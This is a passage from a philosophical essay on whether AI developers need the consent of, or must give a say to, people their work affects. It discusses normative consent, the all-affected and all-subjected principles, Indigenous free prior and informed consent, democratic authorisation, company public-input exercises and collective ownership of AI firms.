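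Estlund could say that Joe has little choice, since people are bleeding and only one trained person is on the scene. That seems a fair reply about the crash, but it helps the developers less. Even if the farmer has a duty to support the search for cures, that doesn't mean he must accept OpenAI's plans. He might fulfil the duty by joining a drug trial, paying taxes that fund a hospital, or supporting a slower and more careful AI project. Anthropic and Google could also make the same argument for their own plans. Similarly, if three flight attendants were shouting different orders at Joe, it would no longer be obvious whom he had to obey.

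### What a developer would have to show

To use normative consent, a developer would first need to show that its work is the kind that people have a duty to help with, and importance alone doesn't create that duty. In Estlund's example, if your religion is the true one, building a temple to your god might be enormously valuable, but a stranger still wouldn't be obliged to carry stones. He would be obliged to help you save someone who was drowning. Curing disease is closer to the rescue, and it would be wrong to obstruct it for no reason. Building a mind far greater than our own because it would be a magnificent achievement looks much more like building the temple.

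The developer would also need to be well placed to carry out the rescue. The flight attendant is trained to handle crashes, and Joe has little reason to think obeying her will make things worse. A developer can point to its engineers and its success at building AI, but it would need evidence that it could control a superintelligence. If many experts think its plan could kill everyone, the farmer has a good reason to refuse, even if he wants diseases cured as much as anyone.

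He could have such a duty in other circumstances. Suppose an asteroid were certain to destroy the Earth next year, only one company's AI could deflect it, and using the AI carried a 1% risk of disaster. Someone who tried to stop the company would be behaving much as Joe does. But the company could give the asteroid as its reason, and even people who had never heard of normative consent would want it to go ahead.

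Unlike the asteroid, ordinary mortality leaves time to ask people and to look for safer treatments. It also threatens each person separately, and people may decide for themselves how much danger to accept to live longer. A duty to help others doesn't usually take away that decision. For example, Joe ought to fetch the bandages when the flight attendant tells him to, but he may refuse to go back into the burning cabin.

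The translator and the nurse would owe a developer even less. The translator may have a duty not to sabotage her agencies' new software because it belongs to them, but she doesn't have to agree that a few companies should automate office work. In an emergency, the nurse in Nairobi might be wrong to ignore a hospital system that sorted patients well. She would owe that duty to her patients and the hospital, and only as long as following the system was a good way to look after the patients.

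## Can a say in decisions replace consent?

A council that wants to build a road doesn't need every resident's consent. It publishes the plans, hears objections and takes a vote, and most people who lose the vote accept the result. Perhaps an AI developer could likewise do without the Bolivian farmer's consent if it gave him a say, meaning a real chance to influence the decision. He might get that by voting, by speaking at a hearing or by electing the people who decide. Two rival principles describe who should have a say.

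### Everyone a decision touches

The all-affected principle, which Gould adapted for firms, gives everyone affected by a decision a say in it. In *The All-Affected Principle*, Fung and Gray (2024) trace the idea to the Roman law maxim "What touches all similarly must be approved by all". The modern principle requires only that people have influence, which is less than approval.

The American political scientist Robert Dahl thought this was very likely the best general principle for deciding whom a democracy should include, but he saw that it could give foreigners a claim to vote. A friend in Latin America had told him, half seriously, that his people should vote in American elections because the results had such profound consequences for them. The farmer could use the same argument to claim a vote at OpenAI's board meetings. Dahl was writing about governments, but Fung and Gray report that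 most contributors to their book on the principle extend it to companies and other organisations.

Robert Goodin took the principle furthest, in *Enfranchising All-Affected Interests* (2007). We can't list the people a decision will affect until we know what the decision will be, and that depends on who makes it. Goodin avoided this circularity by including everyone whom any possible outcome might affect. *The All-Affected Principle and Global Political Legitimacy* (Macdonald, 2024) recounts Goodin's conclusion that nearly everyone alive should ideally have a vote on nearly every decision, wherever in the world it is made. Goodin admitted that this was wildly impractical.

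Goodin's version includes the farmer, the translator in Porto and the nurse in Nairobi, but it would also give the old café owner a vote on the new café. In *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle*, Warren narrows the principle to serious effects on people's chances to develop their abilities and govern their own lives, so failing to get a seat at a new film doesn't count. He also thinks a person's claim to influence grows with the size of the effect. In an example of Nozick's, several men want to marry a woman who loves somebody else, and her choice affects all of them. Warren replies that letting them vote on it would destroy the self-government that democracy is for.

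On Warren's version, the farmer has the strongest claim of the three, because death would end his ability to govern his own life. The translator has a good claim if she can no longer pay for food and housing, but probably not if she has lost only one of her five agencies. The nurse should have some influence over a system that sorts her patients and directs her work. When a decision might kill everybody, even this narrower principle includes everybody, which is awkward to organise but hardly absurd.

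A vote may still not be what the farmer needs most. Bolivia has about 12 million people, so its citizens would cast roughly one vote in 700 in a world election. The political theorist Anna Stilz, whose objections Fung and Gray summarise, points out that a minority can have votes and still be unable to defend its interests with them. Joseph Carens argues similarly about immigration that what a state decides matters more than who takes part in the decision. A strict rule against endangering the farmer would do more for him than one vote in eight billion. But somebody has to write that rule, and if it is bad, people with no influence over whoever writes it can't do much about it.

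### Everyone under orders

The narrower all-subjected principle holds that everyone subject to a decision-maker's rules or coercion should have a say in its decisions. On this view, a government owes people a vote because it can fine and imprison them. But a country doesn't owe a builder abroad a vote just because its interest rates hurt him.

The principle can still apply across borders. Arash Abizadeh argued in *Democratic Theory and Border Coercion* (2008) that border guards use or threaten force against foreigners as well as citizens. He concluded that a state can't justify its border controls democratically unless foreigners have a say in them too.

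The people most plainly subject to OpenAI's rules are its users, since it can refuse their requests and close their accounts, so the principle gives some support to Altman's interest in what hundreds of millions of users want. The claimant who has to use a benefits office's chatbot should also have a say, and so should the nurse if her hospital makes her follow an American system. But OpenAI doesn't give orders to the translator or the farmer, so the principle leaves them out, although the farmer may have the most to lose. Warren objects to the principle for this reason. The principle limits the number of people who get a say, but only by ignoring much of what one society does to another.

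Abizadeh's reasoning might give the farmer a say after all. American law threatens force against anyone who breaks into a data centre, just as it does against anyone who crosses the border without permission, so perhaps the farmer is subject to the laws that protect OpenAI's work even if he never leaves the Andes. But every country's property law threatens intruders from anywhere in the world. If such a threat is enough to entitle someone to a say, nearly everyone should have a say in nearly every country's laws, and the principle loses its advantage over Goodin's.

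It seems better to admit that being put in danger is a reason to have a say, just as being given orders is. The quarrying firm that wanted to store explosives on a lane of ten houses wasn't proposing to govern anyone, but the tenth household could still reasonably expect to be heard.

### Counting votes

Suppose 100 people vote on an AI project. Fifteen would use it and gain 2 units of well-being each. The other 85 would never use it and would lose 0.3 units each.

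If everyone has one vote and follows their own interests, the project loses by 85 to 15. But Fung and Gray think the all-affected principle is more naturally read as giving people influence in proportion to their stake. We already do something similar when we let parents, rather than the whole town, join a school's parent–teacher association. If votes are weighted by stake, the users have 15 × 2 = 30 and the outsiders have 85 × 0.3 = 25.5, so the project passes.

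There is a case for either result. Equal votes let a large majority block a project to avoid small losses, even though the project would add 4.5 units of well-being overall, while weighted votes let a small minority impose those losses on nearly everyone else.

Weighting also requires somebody to measure the stakes, and small errors can change the result. If the outsiders would really lose 0.36 units each, their total is 30.6 and they win. Nobody can measure the farmer's stake in superhuman AI anywhere near that precisely, because experts disagree widely about the chance of extinction. Asking people to state their own stakes would tempt them to exaggerate. Dahl also worried that people who pay more tax could claim extra votes because tax decisions affect them more.

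However we count the votes, the losers have not agreed to the result, any more than an outvoted employee has. When the project passes by 30 to 25.5, 85 people have voted against it. They may have good reason to accept a fair result, but the project's supporters couldn't truthfully say that the outsiders had consented.

The users could try to get real consent by sharing their gains. Paying each outsider 0.3 units would cost 25.5 and leave the users 4.5, or 0.3 each. If they paid slightly more, everybody would be better off, and all 85 outsiders might sign. One outsider could still hold out for a larger share, as the last household on a lane might. This kind of bargain could suit the translator, whose loss is mostly money, but it wouldn't help with extinction, because nobody would be left to pay.

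### The power to refuse

Indigenous peoples have a right that comes closer to consent than a vote does. Under the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples (2007), before a state approves a mine or a dam on their land, it must consult them through their own representative institutions in order to obtain their free, prior and informed consent. Nobody may pressure them, and they must know what the project involves.

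Governments and Indigenous peoples disagree about whether this includes a power to refuse. The article on development projects requires states to consult "in order to obtain" consent, which some governments interpret as a duty only to seek it. Under firmer articles, states may not relocate Indigenous peoples without their consent, and must take effective measures to stop anyone storing hazardous materials on their land without it. In *Saramaka People v. Suriname* (2007), the Inter-American Court of Human Rights held that Suriname had to obtain the Saramaka people's consent, as well as consult them, for large projects with a major impact on their territory. Australian law lets traditional Aboriginal owners in the Northern Territory refuse mineral exploration on their land, though the federal government can override a refusal by declaring that the national interest requires the exploration.

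We can tell consent from consultation by asking what happens if people say no. If a mine goes ahead despite a community's refusal, the community was consulted at most, even if officials listened politely.

Even a real power to refuse belongs to the community rather than to each member, so a community can accept a mine that some villagers oppose. A people's power to refuse a mine also depends on the mine being on their land. If the farmer belongs to an Aymara community, that community could invoke this right against a company that wanted to dig for lithium there, under the UN declaration that Bolivia made part of its national law in 2007. But the right doesn't cover a training run in California, and a community can't keep a pathogen off its land by refusing consent.

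### Which community authorises a developer?

Lazar asks three things about anyone who has power over others: what they use it for, how they use it and whether they are the right people to have it. A wise and kind dictator may do well on the first two, but Lazar thinks his subjects would still have good reason to overthrow him. Lazar defines governing as settling and enforcing the rules by which an institution works, and he thinks the right to govern must come from democratic authorisation by the people governed.

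He compares authorisation with consent. Both can make something permissible that would otherwise be wrong, so both should be informed, public and open to withdrawal. But a community authorises its rulers collectively, through institutions, and authorisation also gives people some reason to obey them.

Lazar imagines a town that uses a computer system to appoint 100 litter constables at random. The system tells only the people it picks and keeps no record. The next day a constable orders you to pick up some rubbish, but he can't prove that he was appointed. Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give him any authority. An AI developer is in a weaker position than the constable, because nobody selected the developer, even in secret.

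It is hard to say which community could authorise a developer. Kenyans could authorise the rules in their public hospitals, but ChatGPT's rules are harder to authorise because the people who live under them are spread across most of the world's countries. The farmer's case doesn't quite fit Lazar's theory, because OpenAI can endanger him without governing him.

Lazar discusses a case in which the people who authorise power are not the people it harms. He thinks a country's armed forces, if they use AI, owe an explanation to the representatives of the civilians they protect, but not to the adversaries they attack. His reasons are that explaining a military decision to the enemy would defeat its purpose, and that an army acts in its own citizens' name. Neither reason applies to OpenAI and the farmer, because the farmer is not an enemy and OpenAI does not act in the name of the American people.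 The military case therefore doesn't show that developers need authorisation only from Americans.

If everyone at risk had to authorise the risk, the decision would belong to all of humanity, which has no institution that could make it. The UN's new bodies on AI can only advise.

A company can't fill this gap by improving its own procedures. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, gives the example of Meta's Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews the company's decisions about what people may post. He thinks such a board can make those decisions less arbitrary but can't justify Meta's having so much power over public debate. Abiri is concerned with whether the public *believes* power is rightful, not whether it is, but the point holds either way, because a company that explains its decisions and hears appeals still needs someone else to have given it the authority to decide.

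### Is participation the wrong remedy?

Himmelreich (2022), in *Against "Democratizing AI"*, opposes the call to involve more people in more decisions about AI. He argues that wider participation uses a lot of resources, overlaps with what existing institutions do, creates moral problems of its own, and isn't the right response to the injustices that lead people to demand it. He would rather make the agencies and executives that carry out collective decisions more democratic.

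Himmelreich mainly argues that the call rests on weak grounds. As Maas and Moreno Inglés (2024) explain his argument in *Beyond Participatory AI*, participation is worth the burden when a decision-maker coerces people, affects their lives pervasively or involves them in a shared system of cooperation. He thinks AI creates none of these conditions. For example, a judge who uses software to decide on bail could already lock people up without it, and if the software treats poor defendants badly, the underlying fault lies in society.

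Maas and Moreno Inglés reply that medicine, finance and the courts now rely on AI so heavily that people in modern societies can't opt out of it, which they consider a kind of coercion. That stretches the word a long way, since people can't easily opt out of banks or electricity either. They argue more convincingly that nobody can neatly separate a technology's effects from those of the society that uses it.

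Himmelreich published his article in January 2022, ten months before ChatGPT came out, and his argument fits bail software much better than superhuman AI, because a danger to everyone alive is about as pervasive as an effect can be. Whether participation is redundant, as he claims, also depends on the person. The translator already votes for a national government and a European Parliament that can regulate AI, so another forum might add little, but the farmer has no influence over OpenAI for a new forum to duplicate.

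The time required is a serious objection, though. If every person on Earth spent half an hour answering questions about AI, that would take four billion hours, or about two million years of full-time work. A random sample of 1,000 people would need only 500 hours, but almost nobody would take part.

Participation can be worth the effort because it can catch mistakes that well-meaning experts miss. Fung and Gray write that the Gates Foundation helped fund about $100 million of AIDS treatment and care in Botswana. Deaths from AIDS fell significantly, but infant mortality rose and maternal mortality spiked. Some people blame the high salaries in AIDS care, which drew doctors and other health workers out of primary care. A nurse in a local clinic might have warned the foundation if it had asked her. The nurse in Nairobi may similarly know how an American system would affect her hospital.

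In *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) reject eight common arguments against democratising AI, but acknowledge that people still disagree about what "democratising AI" means. If it means sending everyone a questionnaire, Himmelreich is probably right that a competent regulator would protect the farmer better. But the regulator with the most power over OpenAI would be American, and making it more democratic in the usual way would make it more accountable to Americans.

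### What the companies have asked

AI companies have experimented with public input since 2023. The best-known early example is Collective Constitutional AI, which Anthropic ran that year with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit. Anthropic trains its model Claude partly on a written list of principles that it calls a constitution. The project asked about 1,000 American adults to help choose rules for a chatbot. They cast more than 38,000 votes on one another's suggestions and could add their own. Participants didn't need a Claude account, so the exercise was open to some non-users, but not to foreigners.

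Anthropic turned the most widely supported suggestions into a public constitution, which overlapped with its own by about half, and trained an experimental model on it. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, Landemore, a political theorist who specialises in citizens' assemblies, says this model was less biased in some areas than one trained on the company's version. Anthropic didn't adopt the public constitution for its products, although in 2024 it added a principle on disability rights that came from the exercise. Landemore says a small internal team wrote the new constitution Anthropic published in January 2026, with input from Claude and a handful of outside experts.

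In 2023 OpenAI paid ten teams, chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants, to try out ways of gathering public views. Landemore, who advised the programme, says it fell far short of what OpenAI's reach could support. In August 2025 the company published another exercise, called collective alignment, in which more than 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked possible answers to contentious questions. OpenAI compared their rankings with its Model Spec and found that they mostly agreed. Where they differed, it accepted some changes and rejected others. For example, it declined to let its models produce tailored political content on demand, because somebody could use that to target individual voters on a huge scale.

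That decision was defensible, and OpenAI deserves some credit for explaining it. But it shows that OpenAI was only consulting people, since it could overrule them. The survey included foreigners, but the farmer couldn't have answered it because he has no internet connection.

Meta has worked with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab on discussions in which people talk to one another before giving their views. Landemore reports that in 2022, nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries took part in one on bullying in virtual reality. More than 1,000 people from several countries took part in each of two later discussions on generative AI, in 2023 and 2024. The topics included whether chatbots should be open with users and how long companies should keep data. She describes these discussions as one-off pilots that measured sentiment.

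The largest exercise took place in 2025, when an AI interviewer built by Anthropic questioned nearly 81,000 people in 159 countries and 70 languages within a week. It asked how they used AI and what they hoped to use it for. The exercise included foreigners, whom Anthropic's much smaller 2023 exercise had left out, but it excluded non-users because everyone interviewed was a Claude user. A Kenyan nurse without an account could not have taken part, however much her hospital's choices affected her.

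These exercises were mainly about how a chatbot should behave or what people want from it. No participant could have stopped a developer from training its next model.

### When asking becomes cover

Maas and Moreno Inglés describe researchers' worry about participation-washing, in which a company asks people for their views and then uses the fact that it asked to make its power look legitimate. They draw on Sherry Arnstein's 1969 ladder of participation. On the lowest rungs, officials manipulate or merely educate people. On the middle rungs, which Arnstein called tokenism, officials consult people but need not act on their answers. Citizens share or control the decision only on the top rungs. Maas and Moreno Inglés add that affected people should be able to refuse a system altogether, and that organisers often don't offer that option.

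The companies' exercises belong around the middle of Arnstein's ladder, which doesn't make them dishonest. Anthropic hadn't settled every rule for its chatbot in 2023, and asking the public was a sensible way to improve the list. But it had already decided to build Claude. The exercise isn't evidence that the public supported building more powerful models, because nobody asked the participants about that.

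A council could do the same with its road by signing the construction contract and then holding a genuine consultation about the colour of the street lamps. Residents who prefer green lamps would have some influence, but it would be misleading to count them as supporters of the road.

### A consultation of billions

Landemore thinks the companies should go much further. Ideally, she wants countries around the world to hold citizens' assemblies on AI, in which ordinary people meet, hear evidence and deliberate, but she fears there may not be time. She therefore proposes starting with the companies, since they can already reach much of humanity through their chatbots.

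Landemore's plan has three stages. Within months, AI models would question people around the world and draft a statement of what those people want AI to do and what it should never do. Participants would then discuss and revise the draft with one another online, helped by AI facilitators. Finally, local and national assemblies, with referendums where possible, would lead to a global assembly that could ratify, amend or replace the draft. Landemore wants the UN to convene the global assembly so that the companies that begin the process don't end up owning it.

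Landemore's questions are broader than those the companies have usually asked, and include what people want AI to do for them, "if anything", and who should govern it. Someone could reply that nobody should build superhuman AI. But Landemore compares the finished document to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which governments and campaigners invoke but no court can enforce directly, so a developer could ignore that answer. She hopes that countries and companies that refused to take part would face consequences, such as losing access to joint safety research or supplies of chips.

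Letting AI models summarise what humanity thinks poses problems. Landemore cites an investigation by *The Economist* that compared 25 leading models with survey respondents in 88 countries. It found that some models were more secular or individualist than any society. She suggests having several models check one another's drafts, though a few companies would still control them all.

For non-users, the order of the stages matters more. The quick first stage would reach people through chatbots, which the farmer doesn't use. He would probably have his say in a local assembly, but those come last, and only if there is time. The more urgent the danger, the stronger Landemore's case for starting with users, and the less likely anyone is to hear from the farmer before the important decisions are made.

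Landemore admits that a draft based on an unrepresentative part of humanity would have limited legitimacy. She points out that men wrote most early democratic constitutions without women, and that later generations corrected the exclusion instead of discarding the constitutions. That is a fair reason to begin with an imperfect process. But the women of the time hadn't agreed to those constitutions, and many died before they could vote. If AI develops as quickly as Landemore fears, the farmer may not be able to wait for a correction either.

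### Owning the developers

Perhaps people would have more influence if they owned the AI companies. *Collective ownership of AI* (Furendal, 2024) discusses several ways to arrange this. Governments could fund a large international research project, offer their own AI models as a public service, or nationalise a developer. Public investment funds could buy shares in AI companies, or the law could require companies to give shares to a fund that citizens control.

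One argument for collective ownership is that developers trained their models on writing, pictures and data that humanity built up together. Furendal thinks this supports sharing the profits, which a tax and a basic income could do without changing who owns the companies. A sceptic can also reply that copying the internet leaves it there for anyone else to copy.

Another argument for collective ownership is that private owners decide what to build, while voters can only react through regulation. Furendal thinks the case is strongest if AI companies could become rich and powerful enough to defeat attempts to regulate or tax them. Critics say that public ownership would slow innovation. Furendal answers that publicly funded projects have achieved a great deal, and that a democracy should decide how fast progress ought to be.

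The answer depends on which collective owns the company. If the United States nationalised OpenAI, the farmer would have no more say than before. He might be worse off, because the same government would then control both an army and the most capable AI. Furendal himself warns that a small elite can abuse "collective" ownership where the state isn't democratic. A public fund in a rich country could buy a large stake in an American developer much more easily than Bolivia could. An international project modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory, would spread control more widely, but only member states vote on CERN's council, and Bolivia isn't one.

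Suppose instead that everyone in the world received one equal share in OpenAI, with one vote and a yearly dividend. The farmer would be better off than he is now, and the company would have to send him its accounts. But receiving a share wouldn't mean that he had consented to the company's plans. If most of the other owners voted to take a risk that he had voted against, he could still object to it, just as a shareholder who lives next to his own company's chemical plant can object to being poisoned even though he collects a dividend.
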